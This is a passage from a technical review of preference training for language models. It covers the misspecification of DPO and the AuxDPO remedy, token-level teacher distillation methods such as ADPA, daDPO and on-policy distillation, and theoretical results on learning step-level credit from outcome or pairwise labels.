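$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[P^*_{ij} \,\|\, P^\theta_{ij}\big]$$

Here $P^*_{ij}$ is the true probability that response $i$ beats response $j$, $P^\theta_{ij}$ is the probability under the implicit reward, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the model can express. If the true reward is in that set, DPO recovers it. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the dataset compares most often.

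The example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta = 0$, where each response has probability one third. Relative to C, the model can express only implicit rewards of the form $(\alpha, -\alpha, 0)$, where $\alpha = \beta\theta$. The true rewards relative to C are (1, 2, 0), which do not fit this form because A and B are both better than C.

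If nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, DPO learns that A should be 1 above C and sets $\alpha$ to 1. This pushes B down to −1, so the best response ranks last. The table shows how the outcome varies with the comparisons when $\beta$ is 1.

| Comparisons in the dataset | Implicit rewards of A, B and C | Probability of B | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0, 0, 0 | 33% | 2.00 |
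| Nearly all A against C | 1, −1, 0 | 9% | 1.85 |
| Nearly all A against B | −0.5, 0.5, 0 | 51% | 2.20 |
| Nearly all B against C | −2, 2, 0 | 87% | 2.75 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.43, 0.43, 0 | 48% | 2.17 |

With the true rewards and the same one-parameter model, the RLHF objective would give B a probability of 66%, for an average reward of 2.42. DPO does not reach this result, even though every label comes from the correct Bradley-Terry probabilities and training minimises the loss exactly. In the worst case, DPO leaves the model worse than it was before training. More labels in the same proportions would not help.

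The team's remedy, AuxDPO, gives every response in the dataset an extra adjustable number $\delta$, which training uses and then discards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Aux}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta\rho_\theta(y_l) + \delta_w - \delta_l\big) + \text{penalty}$$

The extra numbers can absorb the part of the reward that the model cannot express. Without a restriction, they could absorb the whole reward and leave the model with nothing to learn. The penalty therefore limits them to changes that would not affect the RLHF solution, at least when $\beta$ is large and the model stays close to its reference.

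In the example, this means $\delta$ must be equal for A and B. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (1.5, 1.5, 0) for the extra numbers and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for the model. B ranks above A whichever pair is most common, as long as the data contain enough comparisons to connect all three responses.

Gopalan and colleagues compared the methods on RewardBench v2 and on pairs of correct and incorrect answers they made from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. A model was right about a pair if it scored the better answer higher. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy relative to the model before training.

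| Model and test | DPO, trained on similar data | AuxDPO, trained on similar data | DPO, trained on UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | +57.1 | +63.3 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench v2 | +56.0 | +66.7 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU-Pro | +39.6 | +45.8 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RewardBench v2 | +77.2 | +86.4 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
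| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU-Pro | +53.1 | +61.8 | +11.3 | +22.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, RewardBench v2 | +55.1 | +65.3 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, often by more when the training data came from a different source than the test data. DPO on UltraFeedback raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's written answers to MMLU-Pro questions from 25.4% to 27.1%, while AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%.

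These gains do not prove that misspecification was the cause. The extra numbers can also take up part of a pair's margin or absorb a wrong label, and either might help a model that could already express the true reward. Better evidence comes from runs in which the team trained only a small part of each model, which left it less able to express the reward. They report that AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO in those runs, as their theory would suggest. This does not settle whether misspecification explains the weakness of small models in general.

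### What a better objective cannot add

Even if all four criticisms are right, the label still limits what any method can learn. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem covers explicit reward models and AuxDPO as well as DPO, because all three learn only from ordinal comparisons. Reward model distillation provides a finite gap for each pair, but that gap is an estimate based on other binary labels and the developers' choices. Gopalan's guarantee assumes unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise, which real datasets do not supply.

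The remedies also don't identify which part of an answer is at fault. Distillation, for instance, sets a target only for the sum of the token log-ratios. In the Canberra example, lowering the log-ratio of the full stop instead of "Sydney" by the same amount would therefore leave its loss unchanged, as with DPO.

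## The case for giving small models a teacher's token-level signal

Even with a different objective, a model gets at most one target for each pair of responses. A second language model can supply far more detail, because it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at every position. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* that small models in particular need this detail, because they have too little capacity to learn varied human preferences from one reward per response. They argue that a small model does better when a larger, already aligned model guides it token by token.

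DPO training on the same preference data raised MT-Bench scores by 0.34 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B and by 0.07 for Danube2-1.8B, but lowered the score of Danube3-500M by 0.02. The team's combined method raised scores by 0.60 for Danube2-1.8B and by 0.21 for Danube3-500M. The method is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to match or follow a teacher model's token probabilities.

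### Matching the teacher on both responses

The simpler half of the method is dual-constrained knowledge distillation (DCKD). The team first trains the teacher with DPO, which gives a model $\pi_{\text{dpo}}$. The student then reads both responses in each pair, and its loss measures how far its next-token probabilities are from the teacher's at every position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCKD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \sum_{t} \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_{\text{dpo}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

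The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the distillation.

A student trained on a rejected response learns the teacher's probabilities for each next token, rather than learning to copy the response. Suppose the rejected response reads "The capital is Sydney." After "The capital is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 76% and "Sydney" 18%. The student learns those proportions, even though the next word in the text is "Sydney". It also learns how a better model would continue after the mistake.

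But a teacher's probabilities reflect everything it has learned about language, and most of that has nothing to do with preferences. Gao's team suspected that a student trained to match them would get too little help in telling good responses from bad ones.

### The teacher before and after DPO

Their second method, advantage-guided distillation for preference alignment (ADPA), isolates what preference training changed. It uses two versions of the teacher: the reference teacher $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from before DPO, and the DPO teacher. The signal for a possible next token $a$ is

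$$A(s_t, a) = \beta\big[\log \pi_{\text{dpo}}(a \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\big]$$

This is DPO's token score, which *From r to Q* identifies with an advantage. ADPA computes it for the whole vocabulary instead of only the token in the text. It also computes it on the student's own writing. Before this stage of training, the student writes a response $\hat y$ to each prompt, and both teachers process that response. The student's loss is

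$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPA}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \gamma \sum_{t} \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{dpo}}(a \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\big]$$

The inner sum is the average log-ratio of a token drawn from the student, so the loss falls as the student moves probability towards tokens that DPO made more likely in the teacher. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term relative to fine-tuning.

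Take one position, after "The capital is", in a language with only three tokens. The probabilities are invented.

| | Canberra | Sydney | called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference teacher | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| DPO teacher | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Log-ratio | +0.69 | −1.20 | +1.10 |
| Student | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Push on the student's logit | +0.36 | −0.44 | +0.08 |

The student's average log-ratio is 0.30 × 0.69 − 0.65 × 1.20 + 0.05 × 1.10 = −0.52. Leaving out $\gamma$, the push on each token's logit is the student's probability for that token times the gap between the token's log-ratio and the average. For "Canberra" that is 0.30 × (0.69 + 0.52) = 0.36. A position where DPO left the teacher's probabilities unchanged would have log-ratios of zero and produce no push, whereas plain DPO would still produce one there.

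In the third column, "called" has the highest log-ratio because its probability tripled, while that of "Canberra" only doubled. The student would therefore maximize the average log-ratio by always writing "called", which the DPO teacher would choose 6% of the time. Only the fine-tuning term and the limited length of training reduce this risk. In the team's tests on Danube2-1.8B, raising $\gamma$ above 3 lowered the scores that a separate reward model gave the student's responses.

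In practice the sum covers only about 50 tokens per position, because the team stores only each teacher's 50 most likely tokens. ADPA therefore omits any token that DPO pushed out of the teacher's top 50, and so loses some of the clearest negative signals.

The combined method, ADPA+, trains the student with DCKD first, has it write new responses, and then applies ADPA to those.

### Results for four students

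The team first fine-tuned every student and teacher on 10,000 high-quality instructions and responses. For preference training, they used DPO-MIX-7K, a curated set of comparisons, and HelpSteer2, whose helpfulness ratings they turned into pairwise labels, leaving out ties. The table gives MT-Bench scores for the models trained on DPO-MIX-7K.

| Student (teacher) | Start | Fine-tuning | DPO | DCKD | ADPA | ADPA+ | Teacher |
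|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danube3-500M (Mistral-7B) | 2.54 | 2.49 | 2.52 | 2.67 | 2.56 | 2.75 | 5.64 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | 3.29 | 3.34 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.88 | 4.02 | 6.26 |
| Danube2-1.8B (Mistral-7B) | 3.80 | 3.97 | 3.87 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 4.40 | 5.64 |
| LLaMA-2-7B (LLaMA-2-13B) | 4.26 | 4.70 | 4.29 | 4.96 | 4.53 | 5.08 | 5.65 |

ADPA+ scored highest for every student on both this dataset and HelpSteer2. The evidence that DPO fails small models in particular is weaker. On this dataset, LLaMA-2-7B gained just 0.03 from DPO, less than either the 1B or the 1.8B model, and plain fine-tuning helped it far more. The HelpSteer2 results do fit the claim, since DPO changed scores by −0.02, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest. But some of these differences are tiny. MT-Bench averages the scores of 160 replies, so a drop of 0.02 is about three points in total,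 which a single bad reply could cause.

DCKD alone did not consistently beat simpler methods. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, it scored 3.50, below both fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote (3.74) and WPO, a relative of DPO that uses no teacher (3.68). The combined method changed general abilities little. The 1B model's average over six standard tests rose from 42.0 to 43.0, although its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 6.8 to 5.2.

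### Which parts of the method matter

To see what each component contributed, the team removed the components one at a time and had GPT-4 compare each reduced version with the full DCKD or ADPA. A 50% win rate would mean the component made no difference.

| Change | Danube3-500M | Danube2-1.8B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCKD, teacher fine-tuned on chosen responses instead of trained with DPO | 48.2% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
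| DCKD, no rejected responses | 40.3% | 39.9% | 37.9% |
| ADPA, no reference teacher | 31.6% | 36.6% | 46.2% |

A large teacher is therefore not enough by itself. For the two bigger students, much of the benefit depended on the teacher's preference training. Without the reference teacher, ADPA rewards the student for choosing the token to which the DPO teacher assigns the highest probability, and this change hurt the smallest student most.

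In another experiment, the team trained students with PPO, using the teachers' log-ratios as the reward. One version gave the total reward at the end of the response, and the other gave each token's share at that token. Both versions gave a response the same total reward, but the first won 27.7% of comparisons with ADPA and the second won 40.0%, so assigning credit by token evidently helped. The remaining gap between 40.0% and parity with ADPA, at 50%, is harder to interpret because ADPA both uses a different training procedure from PPO and scores the whole vocabulary.

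Gao and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the ordering, based on how many possibilities a learner must examine to find the best next token. With three tokens in the vocabulary and ten positions to go, a learner could need to try $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ continuations if only whole responses are rewarded. It needs three trials if single tokens are rewarded, and one look-up if it has a table of advantages. This count assumes that the advantages are correct and leaves out the work of training the teacher that produced them.

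The results also depend on which text the teachers score. When they scored the dataset's chosen responses instead of the student's own, the win rate against standard ADPA fell to 30.6%, and with teacher-written text it was 30.5%. The team attributes this to the student's own writing being similar to what it will encounter in use. But rejected responses from the dataset did almost as well as the student's own, at 49.1%. A simpler explanation may be that flawed text gives the teachers more to correct.

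### The same binary labels, through a larger model

The teacher's DPO training used the same preference dataset as the student's, so ADPA adds no human judgement about which words were good or bad. Its token-level signal comes from a larger model trained on the same binary feedback.

A larger model usually starts with a better idea of where faults are likely to be, so the labels have less to correct. ADPA still depends on the optimistic view of token credit being true of the teacher, because there would be little reason to pass on DPO's token scores if they were meaningless. The PPO comparison gives that view some support, but it doesn't show that the scores identify the right words, since even roughly correct credit may be much easier to learn from than a single score at the end.

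Even accurate advantages may not suit the student, because they are defined as if an optimal policy will write the rest of the answer. A teacher might rightly favour the opening of a difficult proof that the student cannot finish. A simpler answer could be better for that student, but the teachers' log-ratios contain no information about what the student can finish.

### The teacher inside the DPO loss

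Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, use a teacher's probabilities without going down to single tokens. They need no labellers. For each of 49,839 prompts, the teacher's response counts as chosen and the student's own as rejected. Their objective is that of RLHF with two penalties, one of weight $\beta_1$ for straying from the student's reference model and one of weight $\beta_2$ for straying from the teacher. The derivation then follows DPO's and ends in the loss

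$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{daDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big((\beta_1 + \beta_2)\, D_\theta - \beta_2\, D_T\big)$$

Here $D_\theta$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $D_T$ is the same difference with the teacher in place of the trained model. The second term works like the margin that Llama 2 subtracts for strong preferences. If the teacher strongly favours the chosen response, the student has to separate the two responses further. But this margin is a single number for each pair, so every token still shares one multiplier.

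The table shows MT-Bench scores. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B for the first three students and the full Vicuna-7B for the last two, which are copies of Vicuna-7B with some parameters removed.

| Student | Start | Fine-tuning on teacher's text | Then DPO | Then daDPO instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.65 | 3.71 | 3.72 | 3.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.37 | 4.68 | 4.71 | 4.99 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.28 | 5.36 | 5.97 | 6.10 |
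| Vicuna-7B, 20% removed | 3.06 | 3.68 | 3.78 | 3.84 |
| Vicuna-7B, 50% removed | 1.31 | 2.00 | 2.24 | 2.33 |

The teacher's probabilities helped every student, usually by around a tenth of a point. Plain DPO raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score by 0.61 using only a response-level signal, which counts against the strongest version of Gao's claim. The 0.5B model gained almost nothing from the same step. Capacity is only one possible reason for that difference.

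GPT-4 compared the 1.5B student with its 7B teacher on 300 held-out prompts of the kind used in training. The student's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.0 percentage points, versus 0.7 points with DPO. The teacher remained well ahead on MT-Bench, where it scored 7.42.

### On-policy distillation

A teacher can also guide a student without any preference pairs. This approach, on-policy distillation, has become a standard part of training for open models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, according to *Mismatch Matters* (2026). The student writes a response, the teacher computes its own probability for each token in that response, and the token's advantage is

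$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. Training raises the probability of tokens that the teacher finds more likely than the student does and lowers the rest. The student then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats. On average this reduces the KL divergence from the teacher, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T]$.

If the DPO teacher in the three-token example took this role, the advantages would be +0.93 for "Canberra", −1.28 for "Sydney" and +0.18 for "called". They shrink as the student improves and reach zero when its probabilities equal the teacher's. ADPA's log-ratios depend only on the two teachers, so they would still be +0.69, −1.20 and +1.10 at that point. The two signals are related by

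$$\log \pi_T - \log \pi_\theta = \big(\log \pi_T - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) - \big(\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference teacher, the first bracket is ADPA's signal, and the second penalises the student for moving away from the reference. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses this identity to describe on-policy distillation as reinforcement learning with a reward for every token and a KL penalty of equal weight. Doubling the weight of the reward would move the target in the example from the teacher's 76%, 18% and 6% to 87%, 3% and 10%, further in the direction that DPO had moved the teacher.

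Many versions save memory by scoring only the token the student wrote. *Muted Distillation* (2026) does this because the calculation for the full vocabulary does not fit in memory. If the student writes "Sydney", it learns that "Sydney" was a poor choice, but gets no direct comparison of "Canberra" with "called". *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) scores 16 tokens per position as a compromise.

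*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in October 2025, gives an example of this token-level credit. The problem is to work out how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, and the answer is zero because they melt. The 4-billion-parameter student treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong. A 235-billion-parameter teacher gave the heaviest penalties to tokens that began misleading phrases. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the reasoning before it. A reward for the final answer alone could not have distinguished those tokens from the rest of the response.

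The company also measured how much a dense signal speeds up learning. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result back into the original model. Distillation reached the same performance in 7 to 10 times fewer steps, and the company estimates that it used 50 to 100 times less computation. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) examines what token-level rewards can add when teacher and student share the same starting point and training data. The company's experiment suggests that one benefit is speed, since its teacher was no larger than the student, but the teacher has to be trained first.

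The resulting updates are uneven. In *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in mathematics training, tokens to which the student assigned low probability received a disproportionate share of the total update, partly because the teacher's and student's probabilities differed more on those tokens. This is closer to real credit assignment than applying the same multiplier to every token. However, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a fixed negative value worked about as well as the teacher's advantages on the same selection of tokens. The survey limits this finding to one form of the loss, but the result means that a gain from distillation does not prove that the teacher assigned credit accurately.

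### A smaller teacher

The teacher does not have to be larger or better than the student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined ADPA's before-and-after log-ratio with new responses that the student writes throughout training. For the teacher, they compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and they used a KL penalty to keep each student near its starting point.

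The trained teacher solved 51.3% of the AIME 2024 problems. A 7-billion-parameter student began at 56.7%. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered its score to about 50%, close to the teacher's level, while the log-ratio method raised it to 63.1%. The same method raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 48.3% to 58.3%. The stronger student benefited from what the small teacher had learned in training, even though the teacher's answers were worse. These teachers learned from checkable answers, so the results do not show that a small model trained on pairwise preferences would be as useful.

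### What a teacher costs

Every method here needs a teacher whose probabilities are available, which rules out models that return only text. ADPA also needs two versions of the teacher and a round of DPO on that larger model. However, the team computes the teachers' log-ratios once and stores them, after which training takes about as much compute as ordinary distillation.

The teacher also has to suit the student. For the 0.5B Qwen model, Zhang's team got better results from a 7B teacher than from a 1.5B or a 32B one. They suggest that the smallest teacher was too weak and the largest too different from the student. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) likewise concludes from theory that the teacher must be competent, but that too large a gap between the two models makes training difficult.

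Comparing probabilities token by token normally requires both models to use the same vocabulary. If one model treats "Canberra" as a single token and the other splits it in two, their probabilities can't be matched one to one. Zhang and colleagues compare whole responses instead, so they could use a Qwen model to teach a Llama model. *CTPD* (2026) adapts token-level preference distillation to models with different vocabularies.

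Finally, a student can inherit its teacher's errors. If the preference data favoured long answers, or DPO made some poor responses more likely in the teacher, the log-ratios will reward the same faults in the student. Even with a good teacher, close agreement doesn't guarantee good responses. *Mismatch Matters* reports that a student's divergence from its teacher can fall almost to zero while its responses degenerate. This can happen, for example, when a response starts to repeat itself, because both models may then predict more repetition.

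## Can enough comparisons show which step was at fault?

A teacher's token scores still rest on pairwise labels, so their accuracy depends on what can be learned from many such labels together. People who think token credit is learnable and critics of binary labels disagree partly about how the number of labels needed grows with the number of steps in a response, where a step can be a token, a line of working or any other unit. If it grows with the cube of the number of steps, a response twice as long needs eight times as many labels. If it doubles with every extra step, twenty more steps require about a million times as many. Theorists have proved results of both kinds, under different assumptions.

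### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues compare two versions of a dataset. In one, every step of a response has its own reward. In the other, each response has only its total reward $R$. To make up for the missing detail, they look for a step-reward function $\hat r$ whose sums match the totals:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{\text{responses}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

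Here $H$ is the number of steps, $s_h$ is the state before step $h$, and $a_h$ is the action taken at that step. Developers can fit $\hat r$ on half of the data, use it to fill in the step rewards in the other half, and then run any algorithm that requires step rewards.

This could go wrong if errors cancel. If $\hat r$ gives one step too much reward and another too little by the same amount, the total still matches. Such errors may do no harm on the responses in the dataset but mislead a newly trained policy, which will favour different sequences of steps. The danger depends on coverage, meaning how well the data represent what the new policy does. If $\pi$ is the new policy and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the policy that wrote the data, there are two ways to measure it:

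$$C_{\text{traj}} = \max_{\tau} \frac{P_{\pi}(\tau)}{P_{\pi_{\text{off}}}(\tau)}, \qquad C_{\text{sa}} = \max_{h, s, a} \frac{P_{\pi}(s_h = s,\, a_h = a)}{P_{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s_h = s,\, a_h = a)}$$

The first compares the probabilities of complete sequences $\tau$, and the second compares the probabilities of single state-action pairs. Lower numbers mean better coverage.

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options at each, and earlier choices don't affect later states. Choices in the data are random, with both options equally likely, while the new policy always takes the first option. Each of its actions appears in half of the data, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. Its complete sequence appears about once in a million responses, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576.

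The main theorem of Jia's team needs only the smaller number. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average according to $\hat r$, $n$ is the number of labelled responses, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. For a given accuracy, the number of labels therefore grows as $H^3 C_{\text{sa}}$. In the example that is 16,000, whereas a simpler argument based on complete sequences gives 1,048,576. With 40 steps the figures are 128,000 and 1.1 trillion. Algorithms that receive step rewards also need a number of responses proportional to $C_{\text{sa}}$ in the worst case, so going without step labels costs only a polynomial factor in length.

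The proof relies on different routes leading to the same state. Suppose many responses pass through a state, and what follows does not depend on how they got there. If the accumulated error of $\hat r$ differed between routes, some of the totals would be wrong too, because the same endings follow every route. Since the totals match, the accumulated error must be nearly the same on all common routes to that state. A new policy that recombines familiar steps is then unlikely to accumulate a large error.

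The theorem guarantees an accurate estimate of how good a policy is, but the fitted rewards may still misidentify the faulty step in a response, because errors that amount to potential-based shaping can remain. For example, the rewards could penalize the step after a mistake instead of the mistake itself and still satisfy the bound. The advantages computed from them would assign the penalty to the mistake if the data cover the states involved.

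### The extra cost of binary labels

For pairwise labels, Jia's team replace the squared error with the Bradley-Terry likelihood and prove a similar bound. They also prove one for DPO, provided the model can express the optimal policy. Both bounds contain an additional factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible total rewards. The number of labels needed grows with the square of this factor, so raising $V$ from 1 to 2 multiplies the number of labels by about 220.

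The number of labels needed grows exponentially with $V$ because lopsided comparisons barely distinguish one large reward gap from another. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.8%, so it takes a great many labels to tell the two gaps apart. Jia and colleagues regard this growth as inherent in the Bradley-Terry model rather than a weakness of their proof. If every step can add to the reward, $V$ grows with the length of the response, so the number of labels grows exponentially with length rather than polynomially.

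*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) divides a sequence of $H$ steps into $m$ segments and compares two kinds of feedback on each segment, a binary label and the sum of the segment's rewards. With binary labels, the bounds on how much reward a learner loses while learning depend on $e^{H r_{\max}/2m}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step. With 20 steps worth up to 1 each, this factor is about 22,000 for a single label on the whole sequence, 148 for two segments and 12 for four. With summed rewards, adding segments hardly helps. In this setting, judging many steps together therefore does little damage unless the feedback is also binary.

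### Why text is a difficult case

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The last state and the last token together contain the entire response, so the state-action ratio at the last step is the ratio for the whole sequence. $C_{\text{sa}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{traj}}$, because a state-action pair's probability is a sum over the sequences that contain it. The definitions alone therefore make the two measures equal, as Jia's team acknowledge when they discuss DPO. They suggest that their tighter bound is more useful in areas such as robotics, where a robot can reach the same position by many routes.

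If the states in the 20-step example recorded all earlier choices, $C_{\text{sa}}$ would rise from 2 to 1,048,576. Longer texts raise it further. A policy that makes each token of a 500-token response 10% more likely makes the whole response $1.1^{500}$, or about $5 \times 10^{20}$, times as likely. The theorem still holds for text, but it loses its exponential advantage over the simpler argument.

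The KL penalty limits the damage. The DPO bound assumes that no response's log-ratio exceeds $V/\beta$, which caps both coverage measures at $e^{V/\beta}$ for responses of any length. If $V$ is 1, the cap is about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and only 7.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. If $V$ is 5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the cap is $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is too large to be useful.

Treating many texts as the same state would restore the advantage. Two partial solutions that have both established $x = 5$ are at the same point, even if one begins the line with "therefore" and the other with "thus". If everything that followed depended only on the point reached, routes through different wordings would merge, as the proof requires. The learner would also have to recognise which texts belong together. Razin's team found that DPO's implicit reward depends heavily on exact wording, which suggests that the learner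 often doesn't recognise them.

### How evidence about an early step fades

Grouping texts by meaning creates a different problem. When a good state and a bad one can both lead to the same next state, some of the evidence about the earlier step is lost. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) analyses this problem for both reasoning models and production lines.

Suppose a solution is always either on track or off track, and has a 3.9% chance of switching between the two at each step. After 40 steps, a solution that began on track has a 51.9% chance of ending on track, compared with 48.1% for one that began off track, so the final answer is very weak evidence of how the solution began.

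Emadi measures the difference between two probability distributions by their chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2(P \| Q) = \sum (P - Q)^2 / Q$. At most a fraction $\eta$ of it survives each step. In the example, $\eta = (1 - 2 \times 0.039)^2 = 0.85$. If a good and a bad version of step $t$ differ by $\Delta^2$ immediately afterwards, their outcomes differ by no more than

$$\chi^2_{\text{outcome}} \le \eta^{H-t}\, \Delta^2$$

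With $\eta$ at 0.85, 40 further steps leave about 0.15% of the original divergence. Telling the two versions apart from outcomes alone takes at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1 - \varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\, \Delta^2}$$

labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing a real fault. Solving for the distance gives the critical horizon, the furthest a step can be from the end before $n$ labels are too few to judge it:

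$$H_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\ln\big(n \Delta^2 / (1 - \varepsilon)^2\big)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

The table assumes 10,000 labels and a $\Delta^2$ of 0.2, and leaves out the small correction for $\varepsilon$.

| $\eta$ | Divergence left after 40 steps | Critical horizon | Steps gained by doubling the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13% | 148 | 13.5 |
| 0.90 | 1.5% | 72 | 6.6 |
| 0.85 | 0.15% | 47 | 4.3 |
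| 0.70 | 0.00006% | 21 | 1.9 |

The horizon depends far more on $\eta$ than on the amount of data. Emadi's example uses a value of 0.85 for a semiconductor factory, but the value for a language model could be quite different. Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's choices more varied, which can lower $\eta$ by making different starting points lead to similar places.

Adding a label partway through a response leaves fewer steps between an earlier step and the next label. If all steps have the same $\eta$, spacing these checks evenly works best for the worst-placed step. In the factory example, with 50 stages and a critical horizon of 48, one check in the middle is enough.

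### The limit on parallel samples

Another way to judge an early step is to sample many completions from it, as Math-Shepherd does. Emadi shows that if the outcomes of $W$ completions have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they are worth only

$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W - 1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and never more than $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.2, ten completions count as 3.6 and 500 count as 5. This number multiplies $n$ inside the logarithm, so a fivefold gain adds only about ten steps to the critical horizon when $\eta$ is 0.85.

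To check the formula on a language model, Emadi sampled up to 16 solutions for each problem in a set from GSM8K. The correlation was about 0.49, and 16 solutions counted as 2.2 independent ones, close to the predicted limit of 2.0. Much of that correlation probably comes from problem difficulty, since a hard problem produces several failures and an easy one several successes. Continuations sampled separately from one fixed partial solution are independent, as Emadi also notes. The limit therefore applies more to learning from a set of problems than to finding the fault in a particular solution.

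In a second GSM8K test of 50 solutions, eight had a wrong answer even though an automatic scorer had marked at least 80% of their steps correct. Six of the eight had no step marked wrong. The scorer checked the arithmetic but could not detect a badly set up problem, so these results may reflect the scorer's limits more than the quality of the reasoning. Still, averaging step labels can mislead. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, a 100-step solution has 99 correct steps on average but only a 37% chance of being correct throughout.

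The test of the critical horizon itself used artificial chains with known values of $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.7$ and 1,000 samples for each possibility, accuracy in identifying a step fell from 89% at one step from the end to chance at about 23 steps from the end. The formula predicted a limit of 26 steps. Neither GSM8K test estimated $\eta$.

### When fading matters

Emadi attributes the contrast with Jia's theorem to coverage, which becomes exponentially worse as a process gets longer. This is true of raw text, but in the on-track and off-track example, coverage of the states does not worsen with length, because each state appears in at least 3.9% of the data at every step after the first.

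Both results can hold there because they measure success differently. Jia's bound allows a small error in average reward. In the example, a fault 40 steps from the end changes the chance of success by about four percentage points, so a policy that gets that step wrong loses little reward. The faults that outcome labels cannot reveal are the ones that barely affect the outcome. They may still matter to a reader who wants sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, and many small losses can add up.

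Errors that a model never repairs leave much clearer evidence. Suppose a solution succeeds only if every step is right, and the model gets each of the 40 remaining steps right 99% of the time. A solution with no errors so far then succeeds 67% of the time, while one that already contains an error always fails.

A pairwise label can also depend on more than how a response ends. Someone comparing two complete answers may reject one for a false claim in its third sentence, however well it recovers. In Emadi's model the outcome depends only on the final state, so the model fits an automatic check of the final answer better than a person's judgement of the whole text. The bound also applies only to tests that use outcomes alone. A learner that recognised the intermediate states could judge late steps first, then work out which early steps tend to lead to bad late ones.

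### Problems where only step feedback works

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that choose what to try next instead of relying on a fixed dataset. They measure difficulty by coverability, which is how well the best possible dataset could cover every policy under consideration. When coverability is limited, total rewards are almost as good as step rewards, but they require roughly $H$ times as much data. The same holds for pairwise labels.

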